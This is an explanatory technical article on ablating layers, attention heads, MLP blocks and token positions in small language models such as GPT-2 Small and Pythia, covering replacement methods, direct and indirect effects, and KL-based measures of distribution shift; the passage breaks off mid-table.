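# Ablating layers, attention heads, MLP blocks and token positions in small language models: how the next-token distribution shifts

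## The parts of a small language model and its next-token distribution

An ablation is an experiment in which a researcher disables one part of a neural network and measures how much the output changes. In a language model, the output is a next-token distribution, which gives the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary coming next, given the text so far. The aim is to learn how different the prediction would be without the information that part carries about the input. If the distribution barely changes, the part either did little or did something that other parts could do in its place, and a single ablation can't distinguish these cases.

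Much of this work uses small language models, which have roughly 100 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A common choice is GPT-2 Small, the smallest model in OpenAI's *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). It has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, and its design is simple enough to follow from input to output.

### From a prompt to a prediction

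GPT-2's tokenizer splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position and to which each later layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the sum of its starting value and the outputs of all earlier layers.

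Each of the 12 layers contains two modules, an attention module and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) module. The attention module of GPT-2 Small consists of 12 attention heads, which work side by side and move information between positions. At the position of "is", a head works in three steps:

1. It computes a short "value" vector of 64 numbers from the stream at each available position.
2. It takes a weighted average of those value vectors. The weights sum to one and depend on how well the content at "is" matches the content at each position.
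3. It multiplies the average by an output matrix, which turns it back into 768 numbers, and adds the result to the stream at "is".

A head with most of its attention weight on "France" would copy information about France to the position where the model predicts the next word.

The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 "neurons", applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back to 768 numbers. At the position of "is", it can use information from "France" only if the attention heads have already moved that information there.

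Both modules read a copy of the stream that layer normalization has centred and rescaled to a standard size. After layer 12 the model normalizes once more and multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving probabilities that sum to one. *Transformer Explainer* (2026), an interactive visualization of GPT-2, lets readers watch these steps on their own sentences.

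### The additive form and its limits

Because every part only adds to the stream, the final stream at position *t* is a plain sum:

$$x_t^{\text{final}} = x_t^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_t^{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_t^{l}$$

Here $x_t^0$ is the embedding, $a_t^{l,h}$ is the output of head *h* in layer *l*, and $m_t^l$ is the output of that layer's MLP. The formula leaves out bias terms, which do not depend on the input. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, write the same sum with one term for each attention module. Splitting each module's term into heads is also exact. Most code joins the results of all heads and multiplies them by one large output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the products. For GPT-2 Small the sum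 has 157 terms: one embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one term and still run the rest of the computation, with the stream carrying the other terms to later layers. In a network without residual connections, each layer's output replaces the previous one, so deleting a layer's output would cut later layers off from everything computed before it.

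However, the terms are not independent, because each one is a function of the stream that the earlier terms built up. If a researcher removes the MLP of layer 3, its vector disappears from the sum, and layers 4 to 12 then read an altered stream and write different vectors. The short note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* works through the related case of adding a vector to the stream at one layer. Every later contribution changes because the MLPs and the normalization are nonlinear and because attention draws on other positions. The note focuses mainly on the two nonlinearities. An ablation therefore changes the final stream by more than the removed term. Researchers distinguish a component's direct effect, which comes only from its own write to the final stream, from its total effect, which runs through all paths.

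The note concludes that the additive architecture does not guarantee in advance that any interpretability method will work, so each method has to be judged by its empirical results. This matters less for ablation than for some other methods, because the researcher reruns the remaining layers after a removal, nonlinearities included, and the measured change is therefore a real property of the altered model. It is a mistake, however, to read that change as the component's own share of the prediction, as if the shares of all components would add up to the whole.

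Because of the final normalization, removing one part of the model changes the weight of the others even where no later layer recomputes anything. If the final stream has size 10 and a removal shrinks it to size 5, the normalization roughly doubles the weight of every surviving term. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed every normalization layer from GPT-2 models by training them a little further. This raised validation loss by 0.03 for GPT-2 XL, the largest of the family, according to the conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. A GPT-2 without this source of coupling is therefore available, though its MLPs and attention heads still depend on whatever comes before them.

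### Causal masking

GPT-2 predicts text from left to right, so a causal mask in its attention heads blocks each position from attending to anything on its right. *The Illustrated GPT-2 (Visualizing Transformer Language Models)* gives the example of position 4, which can attend only to itself and the three positions before it. Ferrando and colleagues' equation for the attention module sums over source positions only up to the current position, *t*. The stream at "capital" therefore never contains anything about the later token "France".

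A single run gives a next-token distribution at every position, with one after "The", another after "The capital", and so on. A text of 128 tokens gives 128 distributions to compare.

Masking also limits which positions an ablation can affect. If a researcher removes an MLP's output at "France" only, the streams at "The", "capital" and "of" stay unchanged. The stream at "is" can change, but only if an attention head in a later layer carries the change there. No attention heads come after the last MLP, so removing its output at "France" cannot affect the prediction after "is", whatever the model has learned.

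### Sequential and parallel layers

Not every small model arranges its layers as GPT-2 does. In GPT-2 and in Meta's Llama models the two modules run in sequence, so that the MLP reads a stream to which attention has already added its output:

$$u = x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(x)), \qquad y = u + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}_2(u))$$

In Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, both modules read the stream as it enters the layer, and the model adds the two results together:

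$$y = x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(x)) + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}_2(x))$$

The second equation comes from *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an earlier and larger EleutherAI model. That model used parallel modules for speed, because they need one exchange of results between chips where sequential modules need two. An earlier code base had gained 15% in throughput from the change. The two separate normalizations in GPT-NeoX-20B were an oversight in the code, and the standard parallel layer needs only one, as *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) notes. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used parallel layers at every size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters to keep the family consistent. Common advice was to avoid parallel layers in models below 6 billion parameters, but the Pythia models performed about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size.

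The arrangement of the attention and MLP modules changes what ablating one of them does. Removing attention from a GPT-2 layer changes the input to that layer's MLP, and therefore its output. In Pythia, the same layer's MLP is unaffected, and the first indirect effects appear one layer later. Removing the MLP leaves the same layer's attention unchanged in both designs, but only in GPT-2 does it also remove part of the influence of that layer's heads, because the MLP there processes their output. The difference is greatest in the first layer, where Pythia's MLP receives only the current token's embedding, while GPT-2's also receives context through attention. A finding that the MLP matters more than attention therefore means something slightly different in the two families.

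### Comparing two distributions

Researchers usually measure the effect of an ablation with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the original and ablated next-token distributions. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the ablated model gives less probability to tokens that were likely under the intact model. It covers the whole vocabulary and needs no correct answer, so *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses it for open-ended prompts, which have no single correct continuation. In that work, the ablated model receives the text that the intact model generated. Otherwise, the two models would soon be continuing different texts, and the score would mix the effect of the ablation with the effect of the changed input.

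Comparing whole next-token distributions can reveal changes that the probability of the correct token alone would miss. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) removed the MLP from GPT-2 Small's last layer on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. On the group of tokens where this MLP mattered most, it multiplied the probability of the correct token by only 1.15 on average. The KL divergence between the distributions with and without the MLP was 0.414 for that group, compared with 0.212 for the group where it mattered least. Where it mattered most, the MLP mostly moved probability among the other candidate tokens.

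### Four targets

Papers use the word "ablation" for removals at four kinds of target, and the results are not interchangeable. (They also differ in what they put in the place of the removed activation: zeros, an average, or an activation from another input.)

The first target is a whole layer. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses layer removal, in which the residual connection skips one layer so that its attention and MLP add nothing to the stream. Layer removal has the same meaning in GPT-2 and Pythia because it takes out both modules together.

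Narrower ablations target a single module or head. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) sets the output of each attention head and each MLP block to zero, one at a time, and records the change in next-token probabilities.

A researcher can also replace the residual stream itself. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports a "single-layer ablation" on Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, in which the stream is set to zero at one layer at a time. The term is easy to confuse with layer removal, which deletes much less. Removing layer 20 deletes only what that layer wrote, while zeroing the stream after layer 20 deletes the embedding and everything the first 20 layers wrote. If the researcher zeroes the stream at every position, the remaining layers have no information about the prompt's content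 and return the same distribution for any text of that length. A layer ranking from such an experiment mostly reflects how the later layers handle an empty input, so it should not be compared with a ranking from layer removal.

The last target is a single token position. A position-specific ablation applies any of the operations above only at that position, for example by removing the MLP output of layer 3 at the token "France". Some papers instead use "positional" to refer to depth in the network.

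### Why researchers use small models

Cost is the main reason. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, 24 modules and 144 heads, so a researcher can remove every one of them in turn on the same prompts. Position-specific tests multiply the number of runs by the length of the text, to 720 for the heads on a five-token prompt. The counts stay manageable across the models that appear most often in this work:

| Model | Layers | Stream width | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Modules within a layer |
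|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 12 | 768 | 12 | 144 | sequential |
| SmolLM2-135M | 30 | 576 | 9 | 270 | sequential |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 384 | sequential |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 384 | parallel |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 384 | parallel |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 1,024 | parallel |

Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, chose SmolLM2-135M because it allowed hundreds of experiments on individual layers without prohibitive compute. *No Free Swap* (2026) tests all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium for interchangeability, on 100 prompts of 128 tokens each. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) ablates all 60 heads in five layers of GPT-2 Small, one at a time. Low compute requirements do not by themselves make a ranking reliable, however, and Wietrzykowski scored the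 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M on only ten sentences.

Biderman and colleagues trained all sizes of Pythia on public data in the same order and released 154 training snapshots of each model, so researchers can repeat an ablation across model sizes and stages of training.

It is less clear how far the results carry over to larger models. Lad and colleagues studied models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found most of their patterns throughout that range, which is some evidence that depth profiles do not depend closely on size. But the largest models are well beyond that range. GPT-3 had 96 layers, and according to Elhage and colleagues, the width of the stream can reach tens of thousands of numbers in large models, compared with hundreds in small ones. Some behaviours also appear only in larger models, so ablating a small model such as Pythia-410M cannot locate the components behind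 them. For example, Biderman and colleagues found that in Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on a task came to depend on how often the relevant terms had occurred in the training data. This dependence emerged after 65,000 training steps, about 45% of the way through training, and was largely absent from the smaller models.

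## What is put in the place of a removed component

A researcher who disables a component has to replace its output with another vector, because the later layers need an input of a fixed size. Even deleting an MLP's contribution to the residual stream amounts to replacing it with zeros. An ablation's score combines the effect of losing the original vector with the effect of introducing the new one, so the choice of replacement affects how large the scores are and can change which components rank highest.

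### One forward pass with a replacement

Suppose a researcher wants to ablate the fifth attention head in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small on the prompt "The capital of France is". The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the intact model on the prompt and store its next-token distribution.
2. Prepare the replacement. Zeros need no preparation, but an average requires running the model on many other texts and recording what the head produces there.
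3. Run the prompt again. Layers 1 to 5 and the other 11 heads in layer 6 compute exactly what they did before, because none of them reads the output of this head.
4. At the point where the head has computed its weighted average of 64 numbers for each position, overwrite those numbers with the replacement.
5. Let the rest of the model run normally. The output matrix turns the replacement into 768 numbers, the model adds them to the stream, and the MLP of layer 6 and all of layers 7 to 12 compute on the altered stream.
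6. Compare the new next-token distribution with the stored one.

The model's weights stay the same. Replacing a component's output with zeros can be simple to implement. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each head's contribution to the residual stream by a gate, which is 1 for an intact head and 0 for an ablated one.

Two experiments with the same name can differ in where they make the replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, overwrite a head's 64 numbers before the output matrix instead of the 768 after it. The choice makes no difference for zeros or averages, but a fitted constant of 768 numbers could point in directions that the head cannot write to. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also makes its replacements before the output matrix, in models of 360 million to 3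 billion parameters. It uses each head's average over natural text, applied at all positions.

The choice of which positions to ablate also matters. Li and Janson begin every prompt with the same padding token and leave all activations at that position unchanged. Attention heads may attend to this token when nothing else in the prompt is relevant, and its activations carry no information about the rest of the prompt because they are always the same. The gates in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, by contrast, act at every position.

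### Five replacements

Below, $c(x)$ is the component's activation on prompt $x$, $M(x)$ is the intact model's next-token distribution, and $M(x, v)$ is the distribution when $v$ replaces $c(x)$. $X'$ is another prompt, drawn at random independently of $x$.

| Replacement | Ablated output | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $M(x, 0)$ | What changes if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean | $M(x, \mathbb{E}[c(X')])$ | What changes if the component's output no longer varies with the prompt? |
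| Resample | $M(x, c(X'))$ | What changes if the component behaves as it would on an unrelated prompt? |
| Counterfactual | $M(x, c(\pi(x)))$ | What changes if the component behaves as if one detail of the prompt were different? |
| Optimal | $M(x, a^*)$ | How well can the rest of the model do without information from the component? |

In counterfactual ablation, $\pi(x)$ is an edited version of the prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is" for "The capital of France is". In optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, $a^*$ is the constant that keeps the ablated distribution as close as possible to the original one on average:

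$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{X}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(X)\,\|\,M(X, a)\big)$$

No formula gives this constant directly, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Zero ablation needs no reference texts or fitting, and it works the same way on every dataset. It also matches the effect of deleting a component to make the model smaller. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends it as a clear test of necessity because it removes the component's contribution completely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses zero ablation as its main method, raises the usual objection that zero is an arbitrary value and not necessarily neutral for the later layers.

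*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average $\mu$ and its deviation from that average, $\delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Suppose one number in an MLP's output always lies between 9.5 and 10.5. Replacing it with 10 changes it by at most 0.5, but replacing it with zero removes a value of about 10 that was present throughout training. Zero ablation may therefore do a lot of damage even though the number barely differs between prompts.

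Mean ablation avoids this problem and has a mathematical justification. The mean is the constant with the smallest expected squared distance from the true activation. If the model's output were a linear function of the activation, the mean would also give the smallest expected squared error in the output. Li and Janson point out that the later layers are usually far from linear, so the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice. It may even be a vector the component never produces.

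With resampling, the replacement is always an activation that the component produces on some other text. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a component's effect using such activations, which rules out zeros and means because the model never produces those values. Counterfactual ablation also keeps the replacement consistent with most of the prompt by taking it from a second, closely matched prompt. If the two prompts differ only in the country they mention, the replacement still comes from a text with the same grammar, sentence length and topic.

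Counterfactuals have to be designed separately for each task, which is easy for a template with interchangeable names but difficult for ordinary prose. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, therefore replaced activations with their means when they studied sentiment classification on natural text. They averaged over equal numbers of examples from each class so that the replacement would not favour one answer. Counterfactual ablation also leaves some information in place, since $c(\pi(x))$ still depends on $x$. Adding random noise to an activation leaves some information in place too.

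As an alternative to zeroing a head's output, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) replaces it with the output of a different, randomly chosen head.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from replacing a component into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt that the component carried and later layers would have used. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information. The replacement may cause later layers to process the prompt as if it were a different one. It may also conflict with the information from other components, producing a combination that never occurred in training and that later layers have not learned to handle sensibly.

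They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. It outputs the probabilities (1, 0) for the first input and (0, 1) for the second. If the component's information were simply missing, a sensible output would be (0.5, 0.5), and the KL divergence from the original output would be log 2, about 0.69 nats. If a researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the divergence is infinite. The component carried the same information in both cases, but the second score mostly reflects a confident error caused by the replacement.

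The example also shows what is at stake in an older dispute about resampling. Its critics object that a single resampled activation pulls the output toward one particular other prompt, so that the score depends on which prompt the researcher happened to draw. The reply is that resampling is meant to test typical behaviour, and that a single draw is only a cheap estimate of an average over many. On this view mean ablation is also an estimate of that average, but it takes the average at a different point:

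$$M\big(x,\ \mathbb{E}[c(X')]\big) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[M(x, c(X'))\big]$$

The two are equal if the rest of the model is linear in the component's activation, and otherwise they can be far apart.

Taking more draws resolves the objection only if the researcher averages the output distributions before scoring them. In the two-input example, half of the draws return the original input and leave the output unchanged, while the other half give an infinite divergence, so the average score is still infinite. Averaging the distributions first gives (0.5, 0.5) and a score of log 2, the same as for deletion alone. Li and Janson's resampling scores are averages of divergences, so they include the confident errors.

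People more often describe the worry about replacements as the model going "out of distribution", meaning that its internal state becomes one that no real text would produce. Li and Janson consider this description too blunt. The activations inside a model almost determine one another, so nearly any intervention produces a combination that would never occur naturally. Many such combinations are harmless because the later layers process the new value just as they would have processed the old one. Conversely, an activation that fits a different prompt well can still distort the prediction.

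Training with dropout, which switches off components at random, could in principle make zeros neutral, because later layers would learn to treat them as a sign that a component carries no information. But this would produce a different model. Dropout would also favour spreading the same computation over many components, and Li and Janson expect this redundancy to make the model's behaviour harder to locate.

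### Why the optimal constant gives the smallest gap

Li and Janson score an ablation by its loss gap, the average KL divergence between the original and ablated distributions. They prove that no replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a smaller gap than the optimal constant. The proof is short. Let $A$ be any replacement, fixed or random, that is statistically independent of the prompt $X$. For a particular value $a$, define the average damage over all prompts as

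$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(X)\,\|\,M(X, a)\big)$$

Because $A$ is independent of $X$, learning that $A$ took the value $a$ says nothing about which prompt it was paired with. The gap for the whole method is therefore the average of $g$ over the values that $A$ can take:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[g(A)\big]$$

By definition, $g(a^*) \le g(a)$ for every $a$. An average of numbers that are all at least $g(a^*)$ is itself at least $g(a^*)$, so

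$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} = g(a^*) \le \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[g(A)\big] = \Delta$$

The result covers zeros, means and resampled activations, but not counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the prompt and could in principle do less damage than any constant.

The proof lets a researcher split the damage from replacing a component with zeros into the damage the optimal constant would also do and the excess. Neither replacement contains any information about the prompt, so both delete the same amount. The excess must therefore come from something other than lost information, and Li and Janson attribute all of it to spoofing.

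This reading has limits. The optimal constant may itself cause some spoofing, particularly if the component normally carries exact information and no value means "unknown". It can also understate the component's importance. Li and Janson acknowledge that a fitted constant may activate mechanisms that the intact model did not rely on for the task. A small gap would then show that the model can manage without the component, but not that the intact model made no use of it. They think a model is unlikely to have many such dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity.

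### The comparison on GPT-2 Small

Li and Janson tested six replacements on GPT-2 Small, ablating each of its 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn. They used prompts from the indirect object identification task, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model correctly completes with "John". They made counterfactual prompts by replacing the names with other random names. Counterfactual mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over these prompts.

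| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Mean loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation, 67% from mean ablation and 82% from resample ablation was avoidable without giving the model any information about the prompt. An absolute score from any of these methods is therefore a poor estimate of how much the model depends on the information in a component.

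The rank correlations indicate that the scores are not all inflated by the same factor, so the inflation can change the ranking. Each correlation compares the order of the 156 components under one method with their order under counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson regard as the best earlier method when good counterfactuals can be constructed. Means and resampling give a fairly similar order, with correlations of about 0.83, but zeros have a correlation of 0.590 and put many components in quite different places. Under zero ablation, a component may rank high because later layers rely on its constant part, as in the example of the number that always lies near 10. This is a direct concern for layer rankings, because layer removal replaces everything a layer adds to the stream with zeros.

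For the median component, the gap under counterfactual ablation is close to the optimal one, but the average gap is more than eight times as large, so a minority of components must have much larger gaps under counterfactual ablation. Spoofing is a likely reason. On these prompts, a head that copies the answer would promote a name from the edited prompt, which would hurt the model's prediction more than having no name at all. Counterfactual ablation is therefore also imperfect, and agreement with it doesn't establish that a ranking is correct.

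The comparison also comes from one model and one narrow task. Every prompt follows a similar template, so means and optimal constants computed on these prompts can retain whatever the prompts have in common. Replacing a head that detects that the sentence needs a name would have little effect, because its output is much the same on every prompt and the constant can reproduce it. On ordinary text, replacing the same head might have a large effect, since one constant would have to replace its output on sentences of every kind. The experiment also ablated heads and MLPs, not whole layers, and a correlation over all 156 components doesn't show whether the disagreements are at the top of the ranking or among components with negligible effects. The result is good evidence that zero ablation can change the order of components, but the 0.590 correlation doesn't estimate how unreliable a ranking of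 12 layers on general text would be.

### Zeros and means in later studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly compared zeros with means, usually to check a result about a group of heads. Nur'aini and colleagues selected heads for sentiment classification in Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B and removed them by mean ablation. In the 3B model, accuracy on Indonesian text fell by 53.9% of its original value, compared with 4.3% when they removed an equal number of random heads outside the selection. When they used zeros instead, removing the selected heads still caused the largest average drop in both models. The reverse test, in which only the selected heads remain active, gave more variable results with zeros, which they describe as the harsher intervention. The group of heads matters under either replacement, but the test provides little evidence about how individual heads rank within it.

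*Thinking Sparks!*, which studies attention heads in models trained for reasoning, had less success with mean ablation. In preliminary experiments, the practical versions of it often failed to separate one group of heads from another, so the main analysis uses zeros. Mean ablation may do too little damage to show up in benchmark accuracy, or the groups may differ mainly in the constant part of their output, which zeroing removes and mean ablation keeps. The paper therefore treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads under complete removal, and leaves resample and optimal ablation to future work.

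Zeroing components does not always disrupt a model's general performance. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) zeroed five of the 672 heads in Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school-level math problems, fell by 40.8 percentage points, while the average on four general benchmarks fell by 1.3 points. If the zeros had mainly disrupted the later layers, the general benchmark scores should also have fallen sharply.

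However, Bair and colleagues had set aside a few heads whose removal damaged almost everything. One of these, in the first layer of the larger Llama-3.1-8B, directs nearly all its attention to the beginning-of-text token. That token is the same in every text, and no earlier layer has changed its embedding, so the head must write nearly the same vector each time. Zeroing the head still lowered general benchmark scores by 13.2 points. Mean ablation should leave such a head almost intact, because its mean is close to what it always writes. Zeroing therefore seems to do serious damage here while deleting very little information about the input.

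### Peak ablation of single neurons

Researchers can also choose a replacement for each number in a vector separately. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, treat each number in a head's weighted average, before the output matrix, as a neuron. They suggest that a neuron has a default value when the text contains nothing relevant to it, and that moving it away from this value adds noise to the stream. Their method, peak ablation, sets the neuron to its most common value, which they estimate by sorting its activations on a dataset into narrow bins and taking the midpoint of the fullest one.

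Most of the neurons examined had activations distributed symmetrically around zero, so the peak and the mean were both close to zero. A minority had distributions with other shapes, some with two peaks that were both away from zero. The mean activation of a neuron with two peaks can fall between them, at a value the neuron rarely takes.

One test compared the methods by ablating randomly chosen neurons in several models, including OPT-1.3B. With half of the attention neurons ablated, the share of tokens that OPT-1.3B predicted correctly fell from 55.1% to 44.5% with peak values, 42.4% with means and 41.8% with zeros. The 2.1-point lead of peak values over means is small, since the result for means varied by about 1.8 points between random selections of neurons. Resampling was far worse, at 26% to 30%, but the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated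 text, so this is weak evidence against resampling from ordinary prompts. Ablating half of the neurons at once also differs from ablating one component, because small errors from thousands of replacements can build up.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

The forward pass described above measures a component's total effect, because all later layers recompute their outputs after the replacement. The same replacement can also serve to measure the component's influence along particular paths. Let $s$ be the final residual stream of the intact run at the position of interest, $a$ the vector that the component wrote to it there, and $a'$ the vector it writes after the replacement. Let $d$ be the combined change in what all later components write when they read the altered stream. There are then three possible final streams:

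$$s_{\text{total}} = s + (a' - a) + d, \qquad s_{\text{direct}} = s + (a' - a), \qquad s_{\text{indirect}} = s + d$$

To measure the total effect, the researcher replaces $a$ with $a'$ and runs the model to the end. To measure the direct effect, the researcher takes the stored final residual stream of the intact run, subtracts $a$, adds $a'$, and applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix, without rerunning the later layers. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher runs the model with $a'$ in place, then subtracts $a'$ and adds $a$ back just before the final normalization. In each case, the researcher scores the effect by comparing the resulting next-token distribution with the original one.

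The order of these steps is easy to confuse. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) studies a head in Pythia-1.4B that helps to continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday". The paper describes its "direct effect mean ablation" as replacing the head's output with its mean, then subtracting the mean and adding the original output back at the very end of the model. Taken literally, this restores the head's own output and leaves only the changes in later components, so it would measure the indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, one would keep the original output during the run and substitute the mean at the end.

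The MLP in the last layer has nothing after it except the final normalization and unembedding, so its direct and total effects are the same. A head's output at "France" has no direct effect on the prediction after "is" because that output is written to a different position.

The direct and indirect changes add up exactly to the total change in the residual stream, but the scores generally do not, because normalization and softmax are nonlinear. Kramár and colleagues present the sum of direct and indirect effects only as a rough rule. Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs and cancel. Among the components that Kramár and colleagues' fast approximation method wrongly rated as unimportant, two of the most significant had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. Ranking by direct effect would have placed these components much higher than ranking by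 total effect. Such cancellation is harder to notice with KL divergence, which is never negative, because the direct and indirect scores can both be substantial and positive while the total score is near zero.

Methods that scale a component's contribution to the logits affect only the direct path. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* uses both ablation and this kind of reweighting, and distinguishes them because only the ablations modify the residual stream that later layers read.

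A researcher can also block only some of the indirect paths. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a "pattern-preserving" ablation. The first run records every head's attention weights. In the second run, the researcher ablates the chosen heads and makes the others use their recorded weights. The ablation can then change the information later heads pass on, but not the positions they take it from. In the paper, this method and ordinary zero ablation gave similar results, which suggests that changes in later attention weights contributed little to the measured effects.

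## Measuring how far the output distribution moves

After an ablated run, the researcher has two next-token distributions at each position and must express the difference between them as a number. The choice of measure matters because two reasonable measures can rank the same two ablations in opposite orders.

### The common measures

In the table below, $P$ is the intact model's distribution at one position and $Q$ is the ablated model's. Token $i$ has probability $p_i$ under $P$ and $q_i$ under $Q$, and $y$ is the token that comes next in the text. For the logit difference, the researcher also picks a rival token $r$, such as the wrong name in an indirect object prompt.

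| Measure | Definition | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \Vert Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$ | Which token is correct, and which of the unlikely tokens gain probability |
| Reverse KL divergence | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \Vert P) = \sum_i q_i \ln(q_i/p_i)$ | Which token is correct, and how close to zero a dropped token has fallen |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | $\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \Vert M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \Vert M)$, with $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$ | Which token is correct, and most differences between severe ablations, because it can't exceed $\ln 2$ (0.693) |
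| Total variation | $\tfrac12 \sum_i \lvert p_i - q_i \rvert$ | Which token is correct, and large relative changes in small probabilities |
| Change in cross-entropy loss | $\ln p_y - \ln q_y$ | How the remaining probability is shared among the other tokens |
| Perplexity ratio | $\exp(\text{mean change in loss})$ | The same as the change in loss |
| Top-1 agreement | Share of positions where $P$ and $Q$ have the same most likely token | Every change that leaves the top token in place |
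| Change in logit difference | $\ln(q_y/q_r) - \ln(p_y/p_r)$ | All tokens except $y$ and $r$ |

Ablation studies usually put the intact model's distribution first in the KL divergence. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this in *All Bark and No Bite*, where they set single dimensions of GPT-2's layer representations to zero. They chose KL over accuracy or perplexity because they wanted to measure how much the predictions changed, not how well the model performed.

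The direction of the KL divergence can make a large difference. Suppose the intact model gives two tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and the ablated model gives them (0.99, 0.01). The divergence is 1.61 nats with the intact model first and 0.64 nats with the ablated model first. The first figure is larger because the second token, which loses almost all its probability, has a weight of 0.5 in that direction and only 0.01 in the other.

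KL divergence also violates the triangle inequality, as *Learning to Infer* (2026) notes. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75) gives 0.144 nats, and moving from there to (0.1, 0.9) gives another 0.092, but the divergence from the first distribution to the last is 0.511. A researcher who ablates two components one after the other therefore can't add the two divergences to get an upper limit on their joint effect.

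Measures that compare whole distributions often give similar rankings. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks layers by Jensen-Shannon divergence in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Switching to total variation or a symmetric version of KL kept seven to nine of the top ten layers. Rankings differ more between these measures and those that depend on the correct token.

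### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the intact model gives them the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the first token is correct. Ablation A swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens, giving (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Ablation B takes 0.1 from the correct token and shares it between the others in proportion to their size, giving (0.5, 0.375, 0.125). The KL divergences are:

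$$A:\quad 0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.6} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.3} = 0.220$$

$$B:\quad 0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.375} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.125} = 0.020$$

| Measure | Ablation A | Ablation B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.220 | 0.020 |
| Reverse KL divergence | 0.220 | 0.020 |
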